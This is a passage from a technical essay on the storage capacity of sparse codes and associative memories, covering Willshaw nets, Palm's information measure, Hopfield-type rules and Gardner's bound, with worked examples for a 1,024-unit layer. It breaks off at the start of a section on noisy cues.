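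The guarantee for random sets of features exceeds the worst-case limit only in large layers. With a million units, ten million features and the smallest possible overlaps, the theorem guarantees a 99% chance of success for random sets of about 5,700 active features, compared with 527 if every combination must succeed. With 1,024 units and 10,000 features, the guarantee for random sets covers fewer than four active features, which is below the worst-case limit of 17. The order n/log F therefore describes how capacity grows, but isn't an estimate of the capacity of a 1,024-unit layer.

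### How many codes fit into a top-k layer

These theorems also assume that every unit keeps its value. In an equiangular tight frame or a Gaussian code, a feature's direction usually has nonzero entries for most or all of the n units. A top-k layer sets all but k of the units to zero, so the theorems don't apply to it.

The union results do apply to binary codes, but only if the union fits. When codes overlap little, s of them need about sw units. A layer with k active units therefore holds only about

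k/w

complete feature codes. The overlap between random codes barely changes this, since five codes of ten units still occupy 49 units on average. To show 71 such codes, the layer would need k = 514. With k = 10, it has room for one.

Smaller codes leave room for more features at once, but they are easier to confuse. Ten active units contain C(10,w) different groups of w units, so a random absent feature seems present with probability C(10,w)/C(1,024,w). For n = 1,024 and k = 10, this gives:

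| Units per feature (w) | Complete codes that fit | Chance that a given absent feature seems present | Features at which the risk of any false detection reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dedicated units) | 10 | 0 | No risk, but at most 1,024 features |
| 2 | 5 | 1 in 11,600 | 116 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 1.5 million | 14,900 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 in 37 billion | 370 million |
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²¹ |

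At this error rate, random two-unit codes can represent fewer features than dedicated units can. Three-unit codes can represent about 14 times as many features as there are units, but only three features can be present at a time instead of ten.

More elaborate codes can't avoid this tradeoff entirely. A 10-of-1,024 pattern carries 78 bits, and specifying which seven of 10,000 features are present takes almost 81. If only the on or off state of each unit counts, no code or decoder can reliably identify more than six of the 10,000 features at once. Graded values could carry more information, but a decoder would have to use it.

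When too many features compete, the result depends on their relative strengths. Suppose five features have codes of ten units each, with no overlap, and the layer keeps ten of the 50 candidates. If one feature is clearly stronger than the others, its whole code survives and the other four disappear. If all five are equally strong and small random differences decide which units stay active, each feature keeps two units on average, and any complete code is extremely unlikely to survive.

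We could then accept a feature as present when at least two of its units are on. We would find each of the five with 65% probability, or about three of them on average. But about one in 270 random patterns shares at least two units with the ten active ones, so among 10,000 features we should also expect about 37 false detections.

Shared units make the competition worse. If the inputs from different features add up, a unit that belongs to two of the codes present receives twice as much input and wins more easily. With 20 equally strong features, about 16 units belong to at least two of their codes, so all ten winners would normally be shared units. Each winner is evidence for several features, and the units that would have distinguished those features are off. If each feature has its own dedicated unit instead, and 20 features compete for ten places, the strongest ten remain fully readable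 and the others are missing.

Ahmad and Hawkins describe a model of cortex that selects the k best-matching columns of cells to represent the current input, but uses unions to represent its predictions of what may come next. The number of cells in the predictive state isn't fixed, so several predicted patterns can be present together without competing for k places.

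## How a Willshaw net stores and recalls patterns

An associative memory stores its patterns in the connections between units, so they remain when no unit is active. *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) described a very simple version, the associative net, or Willshaw net. Other researchers had suggested that the brain might store memories as a hologram does, with each part of the plate recording something about the whole picture. Willshaw and colleagues wanted the same kind of distributed storage from simpler components. *Synchronization and pattern separation in spiking associative memories and visual cortical areas* (Knoblauch, 2003) traces the design back to Steinbuch and credits Willshaw and colleagues with discovering how much it can hold.

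The net has a layer of input units and a layer of output units, with a connection from every input to every output. All connections start switched off. To store a pair of patterns, we activate one pattern in each layer and switch on every connection that joins two active units. Once a connection is on, it stays on.

To recall the second pattern, we activate the first as a cue. Each output unit counts the active inputs whose connections to it are on, and turns on if the count reaches a threshold. With a complete cue of k units, the threshold is k.

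### A net with eight inputs and eight outputs

Willshaw and colleagues illustrate the rule with eight units in each layer, three active units per pattern and four stored pairs:

- inputs 1, 2, 3 with outputs 4, 6, 7
- inputs 2, 5, 8 with outputs 1, 5, 7
- inputs 2, 4, 6 with outputs 2, 3, 6
- inputs 1, 3, 7 with outputs 3, 4, 8

Storing the first pair switches on nine connections, from each of inputs 1, 2 and 3 to each of outputs 4, 6 and 7. Once all four pairs are stored, 32 of the net's 64 connections are on. The table shows what happens when we present the first cue.

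| Output unit | Inputs whose connection is on | Count for the cue 1, 2, 3 | Result at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 8 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 1 | off |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 3 | on (spurious) |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 3 | on |
| 5 | 2, 5, 8 | 1 | off |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 3 | on |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 3 | on |
| 8 | 1, 3, 7 | 2 | off |

Given the first cue, the net correctly turns on outputs 4, 6 and 7, but it also turns on output 3. Output 3 belongs to the third and fourth pairs, and storing those two pairs happened to connect it to all three of the first cue's active inputs. The other three cues recall their partners without error.

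When the cue is complete, the correct outputs always reach the threshold, because storing the pattern switched on all their connections from the cue. The only possible error is that other outputs reach it too, which becomes more likely as the net stores more patterns.

### The load and the number of patterns

For larger nets, we assume that each layer has n units and that all n² connections work. Each of the M stored pairs consists of two k-of-n patterns, and we choose all 2M patterns independently at random. The cue is an exact copy of a stored input pattern, the threshold is k, and we read the outputs after a single step. (With damaged cues, the threshold has to be lower and the net holds fewer patterns.) We also treat the connections as on or off independently of one another, which is only approximately true.

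A stored pair uses a particular connection if the units at both of its ends are active, which has a probability of k/n × k/n. The connection remains off after M pairs if none of them uses it. The load, or fraction of connections that are on, is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − k²/n²)ᴹ ≈ 1 − exp(−Mk²/n²).

During recall, an output unit outside the correct pattern turns on only if all k of its connections from the cue are on, which has a probability of pᵏ. With n − k such units, the expected number of spurious units is (n − k)pᵏ, or about npᵏ when k is much smaller than n. Willshaw and colleagues consider the net full when there is about one spurious unit per recall:

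npᵏ = 1.

For n = 1,024 and k = 10, this gives p = 1/2, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. We can then solve the formula for the load to find M:

M ≈ −(n²/k²) ln(1 − p) = 0.693 × 1,048,576/100 ≈ 7,270.

The net thus stores about seven times as many pairs as there are units in either layer. Each unit is active in about 71 patterns (Mk/n).

This reuse follows from the number of connections each unit has. An output unit has 1,024 incoming connections, and each pattern it belongs to uses ten of them. If no two patterns used the same connection, 51 patterns would switch on half of them. Because random patterns sometimes share connections, it takes 71. In general, each unit in a net at half load belongs to about 0.69n/k patterns, so reuse increases with the size of the layer. With a million units in each layer and 20 active, a net at half load stores about 1.7 billion pairs, and each unit belongs to roughly 35,000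 patterns.

The limit is quite sharp because the predicted number of spurious units grows with the tenth power of the load. The formula predicts 0.06 spurious units per recall with 5,000 pairs, 8 with 10,000, and 57 with 14,500, which is far more than the ten correct units. The criterion of one spurious unit is also fairly lenient. If spurious units occurred independently, only about 37% of recalled patterns would be exactly right at 7,270 pairs.

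Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins (1970), in *Associative Memory Models*, tested the same reasoning on a related device called the correlograph, which has n on/off registers instead of n². For n = 256 and k = 8, the theory predicts a capacity of 2.77 pairs. Recall was perfect with two pairs, but with three pairs, three of the six recalled patterns contained one or two spurious points. Performance collapsed when they added more pairs. The device failed near its predicted capacity, although one that holds fewer than three pairs is a weak test of a statistical theory.

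### Where the limit of 0.69 bits comes from

We need log₂ C(n,k) bits to specify one output pattern. In a very large net with sparse patterns, this is close to k log₂ n, so M patterns contain about Mk log₂ n bits. From the formula for M and the condition npᵏ = 1, the information per connection is then

log₂ p × ln(1 − p) bits.

This expression has the same value for p and 1 − p, and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69 bits per connection, at p = 1/2. Putting p = 1/2 into the error condition gives 2ᵏ = n, so the best pattern size is k = log₂ n. An ordinary computer memory, which has no associative ability, stores one bit per binary location, so Willshaw and colleagues concluded that the net stores information 69% as densely.

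The running example has exactly the right load and pattern size, but it stores less than 0.69 bits per connection. The approximation k log₂ n gives 100 bits for each 10-of-1,024 pattern, but each pattern contains only 78, which reduces the result to 0.54 bits per connection. We also need some information to identify the spurious unit. Willshaw's thesis corrects for both effects and includes a case with these values of n and k, in which the net reaches 76% of the limit, or about 0.53 bits per connection. With about a million units, it reaches 84%. As Gritsenko and colleagues note, the net reaches 0.69 bits only as its size goes to infinity. Palm's analysis treats the question of how to count stored information more carefully.

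### Why the capacity is proportional to n²/k²

The factor n²/k² is the number of connections in the net divided by the number each pair uses. In the running example, a pair uses 100 of the 1,048,576 connections, so the net could store at most 10,485 pairs without any two sharing a connection.

A net with every connection on would be useless, because every cue would activate every output. The connections that remain off keep the wrong outputs inactive, and the net stores the most information when half of all connections are off. With random patterns, this happens when the net has stored 0.69n²/k² patterns.

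The packing bound from the second section is about 11,600 for 10-of-1,024 patterns that share no connections. This differs from 10,485 because it concerns connections within a single layer and counts each pair of units once. The Willshaw net's 7,270 patterns are about 63% of this bound, so storing them doesn't, in principle, require any two patterns to share a connection, though it does require extensive reuse of units. The patterns in the running example share connections because they are random rather than arranged to avoid sharing them.

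Even so, most connections that are on at half load owe this to just one pattern. The average number of patterns using a connection is Mk²/n², or 0.69. If the actual numbers follow a Poisson distribution, which describes rare independent events, the connections divide up as follows:

| Patterns using the connection | Share of all connections | Share of the connections that are on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
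| 1 | 35% | 69% |
| 2 | 12% | 24% |
| 3 or more | 3% | 7% |

In the small net of Willshaw and colleagues, 28 of the 32 connections that are on serve only one pair. *Theories of associative recall* (Longuet-Higgins, Willshaw and Buneman, 1970), a review bound with Willshaw's thesis, suggests that this is why the net works so efficiently despite its crude learning rule. A binary connection can't record how many patterns use it, but at half load most connections are used by at most one pattern.

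In the running example, every unit belongs to dozens of patterns, but about two-thirds of the active connections are used by only one pattern. This difference matters for the argument about hidden layers.

### Other pattern sizes

The load that produces one spurious unit depends on k, because p = n^(−1/k). Smaller patterns use fewer connections, which leaves room for more of them. But a wrong output then needs fewer connections to reach the threshold, so the load has to be lower. For n = 1,024, the same condition gives:

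| Active units (k) | Load (p) | Pairs stored (M) | Patterns per unit | Bits per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 8,320 | 16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 12,750 | 50 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 11,020 | 65 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 8,940 | 70 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 7,270 | 71 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 3,220 | 63 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 1,670 | 52 | 0.32 |
| 44 | 0.85 | 1,040 | 45 | 0.26 |

The last column uses the actual content of each pattern, log₂ C(1,024, k), without a deduction for spurious units.

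The number of pairs peaks at k = 4, where the net stores 75% more than at k = 10. But a pattern with four active units contains only 35 bits, so the larger number of patterns holds less information in total. Information in the running example peaks at k = 8 rather than at log₂ n = 10, because the large-net formula overstates the content of each pattern, but the difference between the two is very small. Knoblauch also finds separate peaks for large nets, with the most patterns at a load of about 0.16 and the most information at 0.5.

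These figures depend on allowing one spurious unit whatever the value of k. This favors small patterns, because one wrong unit is a much more serious error next to four correct ones than next to ten. If we allow k/10 spurious units instead, the peak moves to k = 5 and drops to about 10,300 pairs. This peak is still at a smaller k than the information peak.

Average reuse, however, is highest near k = 10. The approximate information content, Mk log₂ n, is the total number of pattern memberships times log₂ n, so for a fixed number of units it peaks at the same k.

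The net stores more pairs than it has units over a wide range of k. Gritsenko and colleagues point out that this can hold even when k is about √n, which is 32 here. The net stores about 1,042 pairs at k = 44 but about 1,007 at k = 45, which is fewer than its 1,024 units. Knoblauch considers a simple look-up table more efficient once there are fewer patterns than units. A sparse code does not guarantee that a Willshaw net can store more patterns than it has units, because at k = 45 it cannot, even though fewer than 5% of the units are active.

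Stored pairs also share more connections when the patterns are larger. From k = 16 upwards, the pairs would need more than the net's n² connections if none were shared, so some sharing would be unavoidable even with carefully arranged patterns. At k = 20, for instance, 3,220 pairs would need 1.29 million connections, and the net has 1.05 million.

### How good the independence approximation is

The derivation treats connections as independent, but all the connections into an output unit depend on how many patterns that unit belongs to. In the running example, a unit belongs to 71 patterns on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. An output unit in 71 patterns has about half its connections on, and a cue for some other pattern activates it roughly once in 990 attempts. This rate rises to once in 240 for a unit in 88 patterns and falls to once in 7,200 for a unit in 54. Spurious activity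 is therefore concentrated in the units that belong to the most patterns.

Knoblauch gives a formula that takes this into account. If P(i) is the probability that an output unit belongs to i patterns, the chance that it turns on by mistake is

Σ P(i) [1 − (1 − k/n)ⁱ]ᵏ,

where the sum runs over all possible values of i. For the running example, this gives about 1.3 spurious units instead of one. To bring the number back to one, we would have to store about 7,000 pairs instead of 7,270, so the simple derivation overestimates the capacity by only about 4%.

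The approximation can fail badly when patterns are large. One of Knoblauch's examples has 5,000 units, 1,000 of them active in each pattern, and only 16 stored patterns. About half the connections are on, as in the running example, but the counts received by the wrong outputs cluster around 0, 200, 360, 488 and so on, depending on how many patterns each unit belongs to, instead of forming a single bell-shaped distribution. According to *Neural Associative Memory and the Willshaw–Palm Probability Distribution* (2008), the approximation has been shown to be good only for extremely sparse patterns, such as those in which k grows with the logarithm of n.

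For patterns of about that size, Gripon and colleagues proved the capacity without assuming that connections are independent. Their net stores M = αn²/(ln n)² patterns, with an average of ln n active units each, and recalls each pattern from a complete copy. As n goes to infinity, a given pattern is almost certain to be recalled unchanged if α is below −ln(1 − 1/e), or about 0.459, and almost certain to be recalled with an error if α is above it.

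The simple condition npᵏ = 1 gives the same constant. With k = ln n, the load is 1/e and M is 0.459n²/(ln n)². The rough criterion of one spurious unit therefore corresponds to a real transition in very large nets. Gripon and colleagues expect the result to hold also for patterns with a fixed number of active units, but their proof requires the units within a pattern to be independent and applies to one given pattern. Löwe and Vermet point out that requiring all stored patterns to be stable at once is a stronger condition, so the capacity under it can't be higher and may be lower.

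### The limit on what an output unit can learn

An output unit stores only the set of its incoming connections that are on. This set is the union of all the cues that should activate the unit. At capacity, the union contains about 71 cues of ten units each, which together cover half of the 1,024 inputs. The unit turns on whenever a cue lies entirely within the union.

A Willshaw net is in effect a row of 1,024 Bloom filters, one for each output unit. Each filter has 1,024 bits and stores 71 items, like the one in the previous section. All of them check the same cue, and each has about a one in a thousand chance of a false positive, so each recall produces about one spurious unit.

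Longuet-Higgins and colleagues state the consequence as a limit on classification. If two input patterns both activate an output unit, then any third pattern whose units are each active in at least one of those two must also activate it, because every connection required is already on. This explains the error in the eight-unit net, where output 3 responds to the cues 2, 4, 6 and 1, 3, 7, so it must also respond to 1, 2, 3.

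Suppose a Willshaw net has separate input units for red, green, square and circle, and we want an output unit to respond only to red squares and green circles. Storing both patterns switches on all four of the output unit's connections, so it also responds to red circles and green squares. Storing more examples can't correct this, because the learning rule never switches a connection off.

The review contrasts this with the Adaline, a trainable unit invented by Widrow that can raise and lower its connection weights and threshold. An Adaline could accept red squares and green circles but reject red circles, for example by giving large weights to green and square, but it would then have to accept green squares too. No choice of weights and threshold would let it accept both right combinations and reject both wrong ones.

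With random patterns, the classification limit causes few errors, because a new cue rarely falls inside the union of the cues stored with an output unit. But at half load, an output unit responds to roughly 3 × 10²⁰ different ten-unit cues, only about 71 of which were stored with it. If inputs are built from recurring parts, as coloured shapes are, unwanted combinations of those parts may occur often.

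One remedy the review discusses is to recode the input with what Minsky and Papert call masks. A mask turns on only if all the input units in a particular group are active. If masks for "red and square" and "green and circle" supply the input, a red circle activates neither, and the output unit stays off. Longuet-Higgins and colleagues cite a theorem that some set of masks makes any classification learnable by an Adaline, but someone still has to choose the masks, and each one requires a unit.

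## Palm's analysis and the limits for other learning rules

The Willshaw net's limit of 0.69 bits per connection measures the information in the stored patterns. Palm (1980), in *On associative memory*, measured the information obtained by recall. A recalled pattern with spurious units only partly identifies the stored pattern, so Palm subtracted the information still needed to correct the errors.

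### Information left after correcting errors

Given a complete cue, a Willshaw net turns on all k correct units and some number e of spurious ones. Before recall, the answer could be any of C(n,k) patterns. Afterwards it must consist of k of the k + e units that are on. Each recall therefore supplies

log₂ C(n,k) − log₂ C(k + e, k) bits.

Multiplying by the number of stored pairs and dividing by the number of connections gives the information per connection. For n = 1,024 and k = 10, with connections treated as independent, the results are:

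| Pairs stored | Spurious units per recall | Bits needed to correct one recall | Net information per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,270 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.52 |
| 11,000 | 14 | 21 | 0.60 |
| 14,500 | 57 | 38 | 0.56 |

The total information is greatest near 11,000 pairs, where a recalled pattern contains more wrong units than right ones. Each recall then provides only 57 bits instead of 75, but the net stores 50% more pairs. A net can therefore maximize this measure while its output is of little use to anyone who needs the pattern itself.

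Palm calculated that a 100 × 100 matrix of one-bit elements can store over 6,500 bits associatively, and a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix over 688,000. These figures come to 0.65 and 0.688 bits per matrix entry. They must refer to hetero-association, where all the entries are independent, because the matrix in auto-association is symmetric, and a symmetric 100 × 100 matrix has only 5,050 independent entries and couldn't hold 6,500 bits.

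Both figures are well above the 0.52 bits of the running example, though the nets are smaller. A net can get this close to 0.69 by using very small output patterns and tolerating many errors. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 net stores 173,000 pairs, each with four active inputs and one active output. Half the connections are on, and each recall returns the correct output together with about 62 wrong ones. Narrowing the possible answers from 1,000 to about 63 provides about 4 bits per pair, or close to 690,000 bits in total for the million connections.

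### Why auto-association yields less

Suppose an auto-associative cue contains a fraction c of the pattern's k active units. The net only has to supply the other (1 − c)k units, which in a large net amount to about (1 − c)k log₂ n bits. An inactive unit now needs only ck connections to turn on by mistake, so the condition for one spurious unit becomes np^(ck) = 1. Combining this with the formula for the load gives

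c(1 − c) × log₂ p × ln(1 − p) bits per matrix entry.

The new factor c(1 − c) is largest when the cue contains half the pattern. At half load, this gives (ln 2)/4, or 0.17 bits per connection, a quarter of the value for hetero-association. Symmetry accounts for a factor of two in this loss. The connection from unit 1 to unit 2 always has the same state as the one from unit 2 to unit 1, so only about half of the n² entries are independent. Auto-association therefore yields 0.35 bits per independent connection.

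A net with 1,024 units and half its matrix entries set to 1 can store about 1,900 patterns of 20 active units, and complete each from ten of those units with about one error. Completion adds 78 bits per pattern, before deducting for errors. That is 0.14 bits per matrix entry, or 0.28 bits per independent entry.

A common alternative is to present the complete pattern and check whether the net leaves it unchanged. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) use this test in *Memory capacity of networks with stochastic binary synapses*. They count all the information in each stable pattern as stored and divide the total by all n² matrix entries. By this measure, the auto-associative Willshaw net also reaches 0.69 bits per entry. But a symmetric matrix of one-bit connections can hold at most half a bit per entry, so 0.69 bits per entry can't be read out of it.

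The running example shows where the excess comes from. If we leave out each unit's connection to itself, an auto-associative net reaches half load after about 8,070 patterns. A ten-unit pattern that was never stored then has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁵ of having all 45 of its connections on. There are 3.3 × 10²³ such patterns, so about 9.5 billion meet this condition, and roughly 3.5 billion of those also activate no spurious unit. The net leaves these 3.5 billion unchanged, as it does many of the patterns it has stored, so a pattern's stability doesn't show that it was stored.

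### How many errors are acceptable

Willshaw and Palm both accept some wrong units. Dubreuil and colleagues instead require that a given stored pattern is almost certain to be recalled exactly, and contrast this with the stricter requirement that every stored pattern is recalled exactly. The table applies these standards to hetero-association with n = 1,024, k = 10 and complete cues. It uses the more accurate formula from the previous section, which accounts for some units belonging to more patterns than others. The last column counts the full content of each pattern, with no deduction for errors.

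| Requirement | Pairs stored | Load | Patterns per unit | Bits per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One spurious unit per recall on average | 7,000 | 0.49 | 68 | 0.52 |
| 50% chance that a given pair is exact | 6,600 | 0.47 | 64 | 0.49 |
| 99% chance that a given pair is exact | 3,600 | 0.29 | 35 | 0.27 |
| 99% chance that all pairs are exact | 1,400 | 0.12 | 14 | 0.10 |

At 99% reliability, about 36 of the 3,600 pairs fail. Eliminating these failures reduces the capacity by more than half, but the net still stores slightly more pairs than it has units. The simpler formula, which treats all connections as independent, would give 1,700 pairs in the last row, a larger error than at one spurious unit per recall.

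In very large nets, the first three requirements all give a capacity of 0.69 bits per connection. At half load, a given pattern is almost certain to be recalled exactly once n × 2⁻ᵏ is small. This requires only slightly more than log₂ n active units, and the extra units do not change the capacity in the limit.

To get every pattern right, we need M × n × 2⁻ᵏ to be small. Apart from logarithmic factors, M grows as n², so 2⁻ᵏ has to be below about 1/n³, and k has to be about 3 log₂ n. Tripling k divides the number of patterns by nine, since M is proportional to n²/k². Each pattern contains three times as much information, so the total falls by a factor of three, to (ln 2)/3 or 0.23 bits per connection, counting all the matrix entries. Dubreuil and colleagues give this figure for patterns with a fixed number of active units.

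### Finite networks and memories that forget

In the table, a net of 1,024 units holds 0.27 bits per connection at 99% reliability for a given pair, compared with the limit of 0.69 for an infinitely large net. A different k would narrow the gap somewhat, but large gaps are typical.

Dubreuil and colleagues studied the gap in a memory that can keep learning. A Willshaw net eventually fills up because it never switches a connection off. Under a rule Amit and Fusi proposed in 1994, a connection may switch on when both of its units are active and may switch off when only one of them is. New patterns gradually erase old ones, so capacity is the age of the oldest pattern still stored exactly. In the limit of large networks, the best version of this rule stores 0.083 bits per connection, about an eighth of the Willshaw net's 0.69.

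Finite networks store much less information per connection than infinite ones. At the infinite network's rate, 10,000 units could hold up to 70,000 patterns. The actual maximum is 7,800, which is fewer patterns than units even though the code is extremely sparse. At this maximum, patterns have an average of 15 active units, and the oldest pattern counted as stored has a 50% chance of being recalled exactly. The number of active units varies between patterns in this calculation, and giving every pattern the same number would roughly double the capacity.

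Capacity approaches these limits slowly because the main corrections shrink only as (ln ln n)/(ln n). This ratio is 0.28 for 1,024 units, 0.19 for a million and still 0.02 for 10¹⁰⁰. With the settings they chose, Dubreuil and colleagues found that networks of 10,000 to a million units reach only 20% to 40% of the limiting capacity, and that a network of 10¹⁰⁰ units would still fall visibly short. The limits are useful for comparing learning rules, but they are poor predictions of the capacity of a hidden layer of ordinary size.

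Much of the capacity lost to forgetting is lost because the network learns each pattern in a single presentation. If the network sees the patterns many times, changes its connections slowly, and switches them off as often as on, the limit rises to 0.35 bits per connection. A network of 10,000 units can then store up to 70,000 patterns with about ten active units each, nine times as many as with single presentations.

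### Compressing the connection matrix

Dividing by the number of connections assumes that each one takes a full bit to store. This is true at half load, but a matrix in which most entries are off, or most are on, can be compressed to about

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per entry.

*Memory Capacities for Synaptic and Structural Plasticity* (Knoblauch, Palm and Sommer, 2010) compares definitions of capacity, including ones that account for the savings from compressing the connection matrix. In the theory for large networks, a matrix with a fraction p of its connections on stores log₂ p × ln(1 − p) bits per connection. Dividing this by the compressed size per connection gives 0.69 when half the connections are on, 0.75 when 10% or 90% are, and 0.87 when one in a thousand is. The ratio tends to 1 as p approaches 0 or 1.

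Half load therefore stores the most information in a matrix of fixed size, but it is the least efficient choice if we can compress the matrix. Compression reduces the storage the net needs without adding any patterns.

Compression saves nothing in the running example at half load. With four active units instead of ten, the load is 0.18, and the compressed matrix takes 0.67 bits per entry. The patterns contain 0.43 bits per entry, or 0.64 bits for each bit of compressed storage, so with compression, patterns with four active units store more information per bit than patterns with ten.

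If the net can remove unused connections, as nerve tissue may do, we could also count only the connections that remain. The same example then stores 2.4 bits per connection. An on/off state can hold at most one bit, so the rest of the information lies in which units each connection joins. The number of bits per remaining connection can grow with the logarithm of the net's size, and it isn't comparable with the 0.69 bits of an ordinary Willshaw net.

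### From Hopfield to Tsodyks and Feigelman

The Hopfield memory is the standard model for dense patterns. Each unit has the value +1 or −1, and the weight between two units is the product of their values, summed over all stored patterns. According to *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory*, a network of n units can store about n/(2 ln n) random patterns if most of them must be exactly recoverable, and about n/(4 ln n) if all of them must be. For 1,024 units, that is about 74 and 37 patterns.

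The often-quoted capacity of 0.14n, about 143 patterns here, allows a small fraction of units to be wrong. Each unit is +1 in about half of these patterns, or 72, compared with 71 in the sparse Willshaw net at half load. Heavy reuse of units therefore also occurs in dense codes, even when a memory stores fewer patterns than it has units.

Amari's sparse model of 1989 uses units that are on or off, and each connection's weight is the number of stored patterns that use it. Gripon and colleagues proved that this model, the Willshaw net and a memory with one active unit per block all have capacities of the order of n²/(ln n)² when patterns have about ln n active units. Restricting the active units to one per block therefore doesn't change the order.

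In Amari's model, a given pattern is almost certain to be stable when fewer than 0.135n²/(ln n)² patterns are stored, and almost certain to fail when more than 0.459n²/(ln n)² are. For 1,024 units, these limits are about 3,000 and 10,000 patterns, though the proofs apply only as n goes to infinity. The upper constant is the same as for the Willshaw net, so keeping the counts doesn't help with this rule. An inactive unit whose connections from the cue are all on reaches the threshold even without the counts, and higher counts only add to its input.

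Tsodyks and Feigelman (1988) found a way to make use of graded weights. If f = k/n is the activity ratio and ξ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, the weight between units i and j is proportional to the sum over all patterns of

(ξᵢ − f)(ξⱼ − f).

A pattern in which only one of the two units is active now makes a negative contribution, so the interference from other patterns averages zero instead of accumulating. What remains is random variation. If we scale the weights so that a stored pattern raises its own units' input by about 1, this variation has a variance of about Mf/n. With a threshold just below 1, an inactive unit turns on with a probability of roughly exp(−n/(2Mf)). To keep false activations rarer than correct ones, this must be less than f, which gives

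M ≈ n / (2f |ln f|).

For the running example, the formula gives about 11,300 patterns. But *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (Feng and Brunel, 2021) shows that the formula is accurate only at extremely low activity. At f = 0.02, the best threshold is about 0.6 instead of 1, because a threshold near 1 would switch off too many correct units.

They also studied a clipped version of the rule, which keeps only the sign of each weight. This makes the weights binary but lowers the limiting capacity by a factor of only π/2, or about 1.57. In simulations with 4,000 units and 2% activity, both versions behaved as the theory predicted. With 1,024 units and f = 10/1,024, the limiting formula for clipped weights gives about 7,200 patterns, while Feng and Brunel's corrected formula gives about 2,700.

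### Gardner's limit over all possible weights

None of these results rules out a better learning rule, so Gardner (1988) asked whether any choice of weights could store a given set of patterns. For every pattern, the weights into a unit must put the unit's total input on the correct side of the threshold. Each additional pattern excludes some of the remaining choices, and the capacity is the number of random patterns at which no choice is left. This limit applies to every learning rule, including slow ones that make many passes through the data.

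Feng and Brunel compare the simple rules with these limits. The table adds the corresponding information per connection, counting every entry of the weight matrix as a connection. The sparse formulas apply as f approaches zero.

| Patterns and weights | Patterns per unit, simple rule | Patterns per unit, best possible weights | Bits per connection, simple rule | Bits per connection, best possible weights |
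|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, graded | 0.14 | 2 | 0.14 | 2 |
| Dense, binary | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Sparse, graded | 1/(2f\|ln f\|) | 1/(2f\|ln f\|) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Sparse, binary | 1/(πf\|ln f\|) | 1/(πf\|ln f\|) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

As patterns become sparser, the number that can be stored per unit grows without limit, but the maximum information that can be stored falls from 2 bits to 0.72 for graded weights and from 0.83 to 0.46 for binary ones. The advantage of sparse coding is that a simple learning rule, which uses only the activity of the two units being connected, can come close to this maximum. With dense patterns, the same kind of rule achieves 7% of the maximum with graded weights and 12% with binary ones.

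Both the graded and the clipped rule approach their limits slowly, though. At 1% activity, close to the running example, they still reach only about a third of those limits. A procedure that adjusts the weights to correct errors could in principle store about three times as many patterns as either rule.

### Nadal's puzzle

Gutfreund and Stein used a Gardner-type analysis to derive an upper limit of about 0.29 bits per connection for sparse patterns and connections that are either on or off. The Willshaw net has such connections but is said to store 0.69 bits per connection, more than twice that limit. Nadal pointed out this conflict in 1991 and warned against comparing the two numbers directly.

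The figure of 0.69 allows a small proportion of the patterns to fail, as long as any given pattern is almost certain to be correct, whereas Gardner's method requires every pattern to be correct. Dubreuil and colleagues explain that under this stricter requirement the Willshaw net's capacity is 0.23 bits, so it no longer exceeds the limit.

The 0.29-bit limit applies to patterns whose number of active units varies, but the Willshaw net's 0.23 bits were calculated for patterns with a fixed number. The limit for fixed-size patterns is about 0.45 bits, so the Willshaw net achieves about half of what is possible with binary weights, which is still impressive for a rule that only switches connections on.

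This also fits the 0.46 bits in the table above, even though Feng and Brunel's patterns vary in size. Their network includes inhibition proportional to the total activity, which compensates for this variation.

### Connections between more than two units

All the limits so far apply to connections between pairs of units. Löwe and Vermet study memories in which a connection joins a group of r units and is on if some stored pattern contains the whole group. An inactive unit then receives input for every set of r − 1 active units it shares such a connection with. The capacity for patterns of about ln n active units rises to the order of nʳ/(ln n)ʳ, compared with nʳ⁻¹ for dense patterns.

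They also let r grow in proportion to ln n. The capacity then grows faster than any fixed power of n, and its logarithm is a fixed fraction of the logarithm of the number of possible patterns. This gain depends on how the units are arranged. In their block memory, which has many small blocks of c units, the capacity is only of the order of cʳ. Like the result for fixed r, these results apply to one given pattern presented complete, not to the repair of a damaged cue.

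The extra patterns need correspondingly more storage. We can estimate the effect for the running example by moving from pairs to triples. An auto-associative net with pairwise connections reaches one spurious unit per recall at about 8,070 patterns. With triples, a given inactive unit forms 45 triples with the ten active units, and it turns on by mistake only if all 45 connections are on. The net can therefore work at a load of 0.86, and if we treat the connections as independent, it reaches one spurious unit at about 2.9 million patterns.

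| Connections join | Possible connections | Patterns stored | Connections per pattern | Patterns per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 523,776 | 8,070 | 65 | 79 |
| 3 units | 178 million | 2.9 million | 62 | 28,000 |

The number of patterns grows about 360-fold and the number of connections 340-fold, so the storage needed per pattern hardly changes. Keeler's *Capacity for Patterns and Sequences in Kanerva's SDM* agrees with this. Its approximate analysis of dense Hopfield-type memories found that the total stored information is proportional to the number of connections, with the same constant whatever the order of the interactions. Listing the 2.9 million patterns at 78 bits each would take 226 million bits, only about a quarter more than the triple connections take.

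Both rows use the same code, with ten of 1,024 units active. But the average unit belongs to 79 patterns in one memory and 28,000 in the other, because the second memory has far more connections to store them in.

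## What noise, correlated data and a variable number of active units do to capacity

In the running example, the Willshaw net stores about 7,270 pairs if the cue is perfect, every connection works, and the patterns are random and equal in size. These conditions rarely hold in practice, and capacity can fall a long way when they don't.

### Incomplete and noisy cues

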